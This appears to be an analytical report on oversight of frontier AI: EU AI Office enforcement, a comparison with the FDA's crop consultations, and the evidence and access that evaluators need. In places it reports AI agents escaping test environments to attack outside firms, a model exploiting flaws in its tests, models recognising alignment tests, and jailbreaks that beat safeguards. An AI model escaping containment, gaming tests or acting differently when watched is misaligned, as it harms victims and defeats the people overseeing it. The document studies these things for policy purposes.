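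A company may release a model only after deciding that the risks are acceptable. It normally sends the AI Office a model report by the day of release, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only its best results, but if a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, five samples will miss the problem about 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

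Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than a model that qualifies as a safe reference, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, whereas AISI had four days to run Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Companies must also give some outside evaluators free access after release, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Stelling and colleagues found no such protection in the twelve frameworks they scored.

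Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The public learns much less than the AI Office, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### How a developer must justify a threshold

For each of the four dangers, a signatory defines risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can currently do. The signatory then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this approach keeps the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin because tests may underestimate a model, the model's abilities may improve later, and users may get around its safeguards. It must also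 forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

Under the Code, a company must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. Companies therefore don't have to supply the numerical risk thresholds that most frameworks lack.

The developer whose only biological threshold is the ability to create a new pandemic virus could probably comply with California's law, but it would be in a much weaker position under the Code. The biological risks that signatories must address include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and a model that helps a science graduate make a known weapon seems to do that. The developer would have to explain why it was acceptable to release such a model without special safeguards.

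The AI Office could ask for detailed descriptions of the evaluations and safeguards, and for records of the key decisions in the company's risk assessment. If the answers were unconvincing, it could now run its own tests of the model and require stronger safeguards. But the drafters did not say how large a change is "significant", and they require only that the tiers be "appropriate", which they define as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. If the company challenged the AI Office in court, the judges would have no number to compare the company's threshold with.

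In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Lena also argues that developers do not have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy to make those choices visible. The first criticism is largely right, but the second is too strong for signatories, which must keep records of key decisions and provide them on request. A public taxonomy could still help outsiders, who have no right to see those records.

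### Who signed and what it means

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign on July 18, 2025. It has the same legal duties as the others but must find another way to show that it meets them. The French law firm UGGC Avocats reported in *AI Act* (2025) that the Commission had announced stricter checks for companies that did not sign.

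The firm also wrote that signing should give companies a presumption of compliance. Even if it does, the AI Office can rebut that presumption, because the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Signing has one definite legal benefit. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which presumably favours companies that have kept them.

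### The year without enforcement

The AI Office spent the year receiving information from developers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission (2026). It also set up a task force with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. The group first met at the end of January 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (2026). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, calls the supervision in this period "very cooperative". This account is useful for the companies' view, but it is not neutral.

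The Commission's account doesn't give the number of documents or meetings, or identify any change that a developer made. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the AI Office challenged companies over weak evidence or only listened to them.

There is better evidence that some companies shared bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other organisations before making them public, according to officials quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission could not yet have fined either company for staying silent, but both went public in July 2026, shortly before its enforcement powers began, and had little to gain from surprising a regulator that could soon investigate them.

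The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates new versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's published frameworks to August 20 and September 22, 2025, within two months of the duties taking effect. Stelling and colleagues found weaker wording in these versions. Legal duties without penalties evidently did not prevent the companies from weakening some of their public promises, though the AI Office may have received fuller documents.

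Google DeepMind's next version, in April 2026, added an acceptance rule for misalignment. The Code may have influenced this change, since it requires such rules for loss of control, but California's law and public criticism may have as well.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to keep risk acceptable. It is unclear whether this was consistent with the Code, because Anthropic, as a signatory, had agreed to release models only if their systemic risks were acceptable. The Code contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic may have reconciled its decision with the Code through the criteria it uses to define "acceptable". If the AI Office asked how, neither it nor Anthropic has published the answer.

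### The powers since August 2026

| | August 2025 to August 2026 | Since August 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' legal duties | In force | In force |
| Getting information | Reports under the Code and voluntary dialogues | The same, plus requests with fines behind them |
| Testing a model | Only if the developer agrees | The Commission can demand access |
| Changing safeguards | Persuasion | The Commission can require measures to reduce risk |
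| Stopping a release | No power | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fines | None | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. It could also face a fine for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model.

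According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if it doesn't have enough information to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. In either case, it must first consult the board that represents the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers began, sets out how much access the Commission can demand. This includes the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't watch what the evaluators do. METR received roughly employee-level access at Anthropic because Anthropic offered it, whereas the Commission can demand such access from any developer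 with duties under the Act.

Finding people to use that access may be harder. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the work that gives them useful experience could count against them. Because the field is very small, the Commission will have to choose between independence and experience.

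The Commission also needs its own staff. When the Code's drafters finished it, they called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. They cited AISI, which has no rules to enforce, as a model for recruiting technical experts. The Commission has since gained a panel of 60 independent scientists and a whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It is also building secure environments for testing models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

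The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These procedures give a company more protection than Anthropic had against Lutnick's order in June.

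American law could still obstruct the AI Office. The same order would have stopped the office's European evaluators from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an American licence. The Code also lets signatories redact their model reports where national security laws require it. A similar order in future could force a developer to risk either a European fine or an American prosecution.

### The first requests

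The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. The later date may be when the requests became public, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about them that weekend.

Some of the requests covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission would not name the recipients and that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave no details of its talks with OpenAI and Anthropic.

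In October, the European Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by agents that had escaped their test environments, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. In three cases involving Anthropic's models, a partner's faulty setup had given the models real internet access. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026). It sent each company two requests and had their replies by November 24.

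Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though it may wait until January. The Commission has officially confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the answers. By December 5 it had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on any general-purpose model. California's attorney general had already sued OpenAI by then, under laws much older than the AI Act.

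### The research exemption

The companies may be able to argue that the Act did not apply to the tests. It excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Some lawyers conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market.

A Commission official read the exemption differently in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading is hard to reconcile with the wording of the exemption, which depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, not on what the model does. It would also mean that a developer had no duty to assess the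 risk of an escape until the model had escaped.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. On this view, the company would have violated the Act by failing to foresee and prevent the attack. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code also supports this view, because signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models that legislators chose to exclude.

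Much may therefore depend on whether the model a company was testing was already on the market. If it was, the exemption's wording offers little protection. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into an outside system in January 2026 is a harder case, because Anthropic had not yet released it. Once Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it had to assess the finished model's risks, and the Commission could ask whether that assessment should have included the incident. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August, so it and the Commission might then dispute how carefully it had looked.

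A company that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service can legally count as having placed the model on the market. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A research assistant that a developer's staff use every day might therefore fall under the Act before any customer can buy it, though a single security test probably would not.

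The Hugging Face attack took place in July, when OpenAI already had duties under the Act but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission should not punish conduct from that period. The Commission could avoid this dispute by focusing on risk assessments and safeguards that were still inadequate after August 2.

### What the comparison supports

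The two periods differ most clearly in how companies that had not taken part voluntarily responded. If Mondaq is right, more than 30 companies had skipped the voluntary dialogues and left their training data summaries unpublished for up to a year. The AI Office then sent them requests backed by the threat of fines, and by October 11 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48. These replies are fairly good evidence that legal powers help a regulator get answers from companies that ignore invitations, though many of the questions were about copyright and had little to do with safety thresholds.

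The difference between the two periods is much smaller for the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed the Code and told the Commission about their incidents before the powers began. The Commission expected to continue the dialogues after August and to use its new powers only where dialogue was not enough. No developer has publicly said that it changed a threshold or held back a model in either period because the AI Office asked.

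Even in the first year, however, compliance was not purely voluntary. Before that year began, the think tank interface (2025) explained that developers that failed to meet their duties could face fines and market restrictions, unlike those that broke their Seoul commitments. A company preparing a model report in March 2026 knew that the same officials would be able to fine it five months later, so it probably cooperated more than it would have with a regulator that would never gain such powers. Comparing the two periods may therefore understate how much enforcement powers matter.

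The summer's incidents could distort the comparison in the other direction. AI agents had attacked real companies just before the powers began, and the Commission would surely have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic even without those powers. Some of the pressure since August is therefore due to public alarm. Four months is also too short to see whether the Commission will use its stronger powers or whether courts will uphold its decisions.

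The AI Office could make a better comparison from its own files, because it should have model reports from before and after August 2026. It could publish how often it found a company's justification inadequate, how often the company then revised its safeguards, and how long that took. None of these figures would reveal how to build or attack a model. Outsiders would then know whether anything had changed, although faster revisions would not prove that the threat of fines had caused them, because companies and officials will also have gained experience.

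## The US voluntary safety consultation on genetically engineered crops

It is too early to tell how much the European Commission's powers over AI add to voluntary cooperation, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a voluntary consultation on genetically engineered crops since the 1990s. Scientists create these crops by inserting genes, often from another species, for example so that corn makes its own insecticide. The FDA invites developers to share their own safety assessments before they sell the food. Developers may lawfully skip the consultation, and the FDA does not approve the crops that go through it. Yet in 2001 the agency believed that every developer with such a crop on the American market had taken part.

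### How a consultation works

American law requires the FDA to approve a food additive before anyone sells it, unless the substance is generally recognised as safe. According to FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001), the agency presumes that inserted genetic material is safe, and usually presumes the same of the resulting proteins if they resemble ones people already eat. Most engineered crops therefore need no approval under this law, and the developer is the first to judge whether its crop is an exception.

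The consultation lets the agency check that judgement. FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* and GAO's *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002), a review for Congress, describe the steps:

1. The developer may meet FDA staff early on to discuss which safety data matter. Companies that have already been through the process with a similar crop often skip this meeting.
2. The developer tests the crop, writes its own safety assessment and sends the FDA a summary.
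3. A team that generally includes a molecular biologist, a chemist, a toxicologist and a nutritionist reads the summary. They consider, for example, whether the food contains a new toxin or allergen and whether its nutrients differ from those of the ordinary crop.
4. If the team finds a gap, it asks the developer for more information.
5. When every member of the team agrees, the FDA writes a memo for its files, sends the developer a closing letter and adds the consultation to a public list.

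FDA officials told GAO that this generally took between 18 months and three years.

In the closing letter, the FDA tells the developer that it has no questions about the assessment and reminds the developer that it remains legally responsible for the safety of the food. The agency does not declare the food safe. It attributes the main conclusion to the developer, writing that "it is our understanding" that the developer has concluded the crop needs no approval.

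The FDA keeps its ordinary powers over unsafe food throughout. It can ask a court to stop a company from selling the food, to convict those responsible or to let the agency seize the food. If it decides that an inserted substance is not generally recognised as safe, it can treat the substance as a food additive, which the company may not sell without approval. One company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans meant for animal feed, found that people with nut allergies were also allergic to the beans, and never sold them. The FDA later wrote that selling such beans without disclosing the allergen would probably have been illegal, and that in some cases a label might not have been enough.

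### What developers chose to send

The FDA's guidance names the subjects a developer should cover, including toxins, allergens and nutrients, but leaves most of the choice of tests to the company. In January 2003 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that supports genetic engineering in principle, published Gurian-Sherman's *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*. *Holes* examined the files of 14 of the 53 consultations completed between 1994 and 2001. The sample was chosen to cover a range of genes, companies and years, so it was not random.

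Submissions to the FDA ranged from 10 or 20 pages to hundreds. Of three developers of engineered tomatoes, one measured three of the plant's natural toxins, while the other two measured only one. Those two did not explain why, and the FDA did not ask them to.

The agency did ask for more information in six of the 14 cases, and in three of them the developer did not provide it:

| Crop | What the FDA wanted | What the developer did | How the FDA closed the file |
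|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant corn (MON 809) | Nutrient data on the leaves and stalks that cattle eat | Replied that it had none | Limited its "no further questions" to the grain |
| Insect-resistant corn (event 176) | Nutrient data on the same parts of the plant | Sent the protein content, and argued that other changes would have shown up in the plant's growth | Noted that more analysis would have strengthened the assessment |
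| Insect-resistant corn (Cry1F) | The highest and lowest value for each nutrient, as well as the average | Replied that these would not significantly improve the data | Completed the review without them |

Six requests, three of them refused, are a small sample for estimating how often developers refuse. Even if the files had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, at the 95% confidence level. The missing data concerned nutrients, and in two cases only cattle feed. Some of the requests were mild. For event 176, the FDA had said only that the information would be "helpful". The study is good evidence that a developer could turn down a modest request and still finish the process, but it does not show that companies withheld data on a serious danger.

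The FDA's account was more favourable. Its officials had told GAO in 2002 that companies always cooperated when their data were insufficient, and GAO found the same in the cases it examined. In one of the agency's examples, a company assumed that only a certain piece of DNA had entered its tomato. The FDA asked for proof, and the company tested the tomato and found extra DNA.

Laura Tarantino, a senior FDA official, had not seen the 2003 study but replied that companies had provided all the data the agency considered important, according to a Washington Post article reposted in GMWatch's *FDA missed obvious errors with harmful GM compounds* (2003). The two accounts are compatible if officials did not count mild suggestions as requests for important data. But FDA staff had written in the event 176 file that they wanted more data than they received.

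A bigger problem is that the FDA sometimes failed to ask questions. In two files, a developer argued that a new protein was safe because people were already exposed to it through a virus found in the human gut and in drinking water. Gurian-Sherman found that none of the papers the company cited reported the virus or the protein in either place. The public files contain no sign that the FDA noticed. A legal power to demand data would not have helped, because the submission already included the papers.

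Officials from a major biotechnology company told GAO that the FDA had never reviewed the raw data behind a submission, though it was free to. The agency relied partly on the criminal penalties for deliberately submitting false data and on competitors, who made most of the requests for access to the files and had an incentive to find mistakes. GAO recommended that the FDA check raw data at random and explain its reasoning more fully in its memos, and the agency agreed that both would help.

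### The proposal to make notice mandatory

In January 2001 the FDA proposed a rule that would have required developers to notify it, with supporting data, at least 120 days before selling a new engineered food. It had held three public meetings in 1999 and received more than 35,000 written comments. Nobody had presented new evidence that the foods on sale were unsafe, but some people doubted that companies would keep consulting the FDA voluntarily. The FDA also expected more complex crops and more imports from countries whose developers it might not know about.

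The rule would have made the process much more open. The FDA announces a consultation only when it is complete, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers gave up after a difficult question. Under the proposal, the FDA would have announced each notice when it arrived. The public would also have learned the agency's reply, which could be that it had no questions, that it needed more time, that the notice did "not provide a basis", or that the developer had withdrawn. However, the FDA did not propose to require its approval for all engineered foods, and Gurian-Sherman objected that the rule would not fundamentally change how the agency reviewed them.

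Much of the industry supported the rule, including the Food Marketing Institute (2001), which represents food retailers. Just Food reported that the president of BIO, the biotechnology companies' trade body, welcomed the rule as a way to maintain consumer confidence. The free-market think tank CEI opposed it, arguing that all methods of plant breeding can have unexpected effects and that the FDA should not single out one of them.

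The FDA had hoped to finish the rule as early as the 2003 fiscal year. By July 2008 it still had not done so, according to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), and officials said that the rule might no longer be needed because the voluntary process was working well. That is a weak reason to drop the rule. If every company already takes part, a duty to notify adds very little work for them, and it would matter most for the first company that decided not to take part. The programme is still voluntary, and in its 2024 guidance for genome-edited plants the FDA again recommended consultation without requiring it.

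### Why companies took part

By July 2008, the FDA had completed 72 consultations, and in its experience companies did not sell an engineered crop until they had received its letter. Approvals by the US Department of Agriculture provide some independent support for this. The department separately decides whether to release engineered crops from its planting controls, which is the usual route to market, and it had approved 73 petitions by the same month. The two totals may not cover exactly the same crops, but many more approvals than consultations would have suggested that many developers were skipping the FDA.

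One reason for companies to take part was to reassure buyers. The industry had recognised in the early 1990s that the public would not trust engineered food without some oversight, and GAO reported that the FDA's letter generally helped companies market their products. Mistakes could also be expensive for the whole industry. In 2006, traces of an engineered rice still under government controls were found in ordinary American rice, and several countries refused shipments, threatening exports worth $1.3 billion. A rice industry representative told GAO that an earlier safety notice would have reduced the losses, although the rice had not reached the market because a company skipped a consultation.

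Legal liability probably mattered too. The developer is responsible for the food with or without a letter from the FDA, but a company that has answered the agency's questions can defend itself better than one that avoided them. CEI cited liability and brand reputation as reasons companies would sell only safe food even without a new rule.

The FDA's wider powers made skipping the consultation even riskier. A company that went straight to market could find out, after farmers had planted the crop, that the agency considered its new protein an unapproved additive. Consulting first removed much of that uncertainty and took fairly little extra work. BIO (2017) wrote that its members did not find the FDA's requests for information unduly burdensome. Many developers also had to produce data for other agencies anyway. In half of the 14 files that Gurian-Sherman examined, the main inserted gene fell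 under the Environmental Protection Agency, whose review of built-in pesticides is mandatory.

These reasons all applied at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The threat of additive regulation seems to have been effective in getting companies to consult the FDA, but less useful once the consultations began. The FDA was unlikely to start a formal approval process over the nutrients in cattle feed, and the developers of the three corn lines presumably knew it.

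### How far the comparison with AI goes

The procedure closely resembles METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In both, the company writes the safety argument, and an outside reviewer asks questions but does not give approval. The main difference is what the reviewer can compare the product with.

The FDA and the developer compare an engineered tomato with an ordinary one and treat it as equally safe if its toxins, allergens and nutrients fall within the normal range. This comparison largely settles how much risk is acceptable. AI developers who judge a model by its marginal risk also use a baseline, but theirs is less stable than the ordinary tomato because it changes with each release.

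The FDA also saw many similar cases. The first 45 consultations covered only 11 crops and nine general types of modification, so its staff could reuse what they had learned. A new AI model may improve at hacking, biology and research all at once. Unlike an engineered crop, it may also recognise a test and behave differently, and the harm it does depends partly on who uses it.

Crops are harder to test than this suggests. Pelletier (2005) found in *Science, Law, and Politics in the Food and Drug Administration's Genetically Engineered Foods Policy* that the FDA could not identify methods for detecting unintended toxins and allergens when it wrote its 1992 policy. Even a standard test can depend heavily on its settings. Food allergens often survive digestion, so developers mix a new protein with a stomach enzyme to see whether it breaks down. Gurian-Sherman calculated from one developer's later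 papers that it had used 800 parts of enzyme to one part of protein for one crop and 1,650 to one for another. International guidance published in 2001 recommended about 6.5 to one. Using that much more enzyme makes a protein more likely to break down and pass the test. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because a model can look much less capable if they don't give it the right tools or enough time.

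A clearer difference is how quickly AI models change. Anthropic went through three versions of Claude Mythos 5 between June and November 2026. An 18-month review would have finished long after customers had switched to a newer version. A crop's inserted gene is meant to stay the same across generations, so the FDA's conclusions remain relevant for years, whereas findings about an AI model can go out of date within weeks.

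The reviewer's power to act when voluntary cooperation fails may matter even more. METR, AISI and CAISI have nothing like the FDA's power to move a product into a stricter approval process. The EU's AI Office is probably the closest match to the FDA, as it also prefers dialogue but now has legal powers. Crop companies' willingness to consult the FDA is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would cooperate as reliably with a reviewer that lacks such powers.

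Using a fallback power after release is difficult in both fields. StarLink, an engineered corn that American regulators had approved only for animal feed, got into human food in 2000. More than two years later, Japanese inspectors were still finding traces of it in American shipments, according to a farm news report that GMWatch reposted. Those inspectors could at least test each cargo, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it on private computers that inspectors will not see.

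## What information and cooperation a review needs

AI reviewers have no baseline as stable as the ordinary tomato the FDA used for comparison, so they depend more on what developers show them. The table compares the eight cases. "Placement" means whether the threshold is in the right place, and "crossing" means whether a model has reached it.

| Case | Questions it could help answer | Documents seen | Model access | Time | Control over publication | Power to insist |
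|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework scoring and GAO's covert test | Placement and safeguards, both in part | Published frameworks | Ordinary customer accounts | Up to the reviewer | Reviewer | None |
| AISI | Crossing; safeguards in part | What developers choose to share | Before release, sometimes without safeguards | Four days for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | AISI publishes some findings | None |
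| US voluntary review | Crossing; safeguards in part | Not public | Before release, often with weaker safeguards | Up to 30 days | Government publishes little | None in the review, but export controls outside it |
| METR | Crossing, safeguards and some compliance | Unredacted risk reports and internal answers | Internal models in some reviews | About three to ten weeks | Company can redact, and could veto some reviews | None |
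| Auditors under the White House accord | Mainly compliance | Not specified | Not specified | No deadline for findings | Report goes to the company's board committee | None |
| California | Compliance | Published frameworks, confidential summaries and incident reports | None | No review before release | Company can redact; incident reports stay confidential | Fines, but no say over thresholds |
| EU AI Office | All four | Unredacted frameworks, model reports and records on request | Can demand weights and code | Model report normally due by release | Public gets summaries at most | Demands for information, fines and recalls |
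| FDA crop consultation | Rough equivalent of crossing | Developer's summary of its tests | None; the FDA relied on developers' tests | 18 months to three years | FDA publishes the outcome | None in the consultation, but strong powers over unsafe food |

Among reviewers, only the AI Office can demand the evidence it needs to judge whether a threshold is set in the right place. Most other reviewers test a model against a threshold, or a company against its policy, without assessing the threshold itself.

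Reviewers rarely get deep access to both models and documents. AISI can run a model without safeguards, but nothing public suggests that it reads a developer's release decisions or incident logs. California receives incident reports but cannot use SB 53 to test a model. METR has no legal power, but it has come closest to getting both kinds of access, though only at companies that agreed to it.

### The minimum evidence for each question

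A reviewer can judge where a threshold belongs without using the AI model, but needs the developer's risk model: what it assumes about attackers and acceptable harm, and how it estimates the chance of harm from a test result. Detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about attackers, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025. Governments are more likely to have that information, so a government reviewer should make its own estimates and compare them with the developer's.

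To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers need a version with reduced safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. UK AISI asks for both the version customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the tester chooses).

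A test's computing budget can change its result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

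Testers also need the developer's own test records, including failed runs, because the developer has had longer to learn which tools and instructions bring out a model's abilities. They need full transcripts as well as scores so they can check how the model completed its tasks. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 first suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about six hours once METR discounted successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. A review also needs a test result, set in advance, that counts as reaching the threshold.

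To test safeguards, the reviewer has to attack the version of the system that customers will use. The reviewer also needs internal logs, which show how often filters blocked a request and how quickly staff responded to alerts, and incident records, which show what the safeguards missed. Staff interviews can show whether these records are complete.

Checking compliance takes much less access to the model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show who is responsible. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how the company carries out its policy. Operational sources include staff interviews and observation of a procedure from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs and test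 results. A reviewer who sees only structural sources could learn that the company has a safety officer, but not whether anyone listened to that officer.

The reviewer must also turn general promises into specific checks. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, a company promises that its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) will stay accurate after release. The checks include whether two named employees monitor the safety case, whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter, and whether staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release. Such checks make a vague framework much easier to audit, but Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a firm it hires, to write them. A company could choose easy checks and pass them all without achieving their purpose, so the reviewer should have a say in which checks are used.

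### Why queries alone are not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor sends the model requests and reads its answers.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens up the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the signals inside it as it works) and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. The auditor can also fine-tune it.
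- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

The main argument is that a finite number of harmless answers cannot rule out a failure without further assumptions. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss the unusual phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

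Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If the auditor can only query the model, they have to collect examples and look for a pattern. White-box access also lets them test whether a separate program can detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers, though the program might have missed something. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

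White-box access is more clearly useful for finding attacks, because software can use gradients to search for inputs that break a safeguard. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, where they could see the internals. Fine-tuning can also bring back abilities that a developer has trained a model not to show, sometimes with only a few examples.

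*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the minimum may not be enough. Queries cover most of what matters when testing a chatbot's filter against ordinary customers, but they are much less useful for finding a rare hidden behaviour or estimating what a thief could do with stolen weights.

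*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for external evaluators, each combining model access, information and time. At the first level, evaluators can query helpful-only versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off filters, but they get little background information. The second level adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. The third adds full access to the model's internals and to the developer's complete test reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer the second level now without significant security risks.

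For the first two levels, Charnock and colleagues keep the EU Code's figure of at least 20 business days, and for the third they recommend longer. In practice, evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also point out that these forms of access do not fully replace one another. An evaluator with the complete training data may still need white-box access to find a hidden trigger, and thousands of pages of documents are of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read them.

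### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction p of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures, 300 trials support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 475 trials to support the 1% bound. Even 0.1% may be too high for a dangerous capability, since an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

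These bounds hold only if the trials are independent, the attacks are as strong as those the safeguard will face, and the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. The next table uses invented figures to show how much each assumption matters.

| How the tester got 300 clean trials | 95% upper bound on the real failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independent, strong attacks on a model that doesn't recognise tests | 1% |
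| 30 ideas for attacks, each reworded ten times | About 10% |
| Attacks that work a fifth as often as a skilled attacker's | 5% |
| A model that recognises half the trials as tests and behaves well in those | 2% |
| All three problems at once | About 90% |

In the second row, all ten rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, so the tester has only 30 independent trials. In the last row, the model also recognises half of the 30 ideas, which leaves 15 trials. If all 15 are clean, the upper bound on the success rate is about 18% for the tester's weak attacks, and therefore about 90% for a skilled attacker's.

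*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends varied test questions so that quirks they share don't distort the result. It also warns that poor elicitation, meaning weak efforts to draw out a model's abilities, can lead testers to misjudge those abilities significantly. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Britain and the United States. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts built software that repeated a successful jailbreak at each step of a conversation. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. Simpler prompts might not have revealed this weakness.

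Test recognition is harder to correct for. Apollo Research examined whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, so the 52% cannot simply replace the "half" in the table. But if a model recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, even a million clean trials would not show how it behaves elsewhere.

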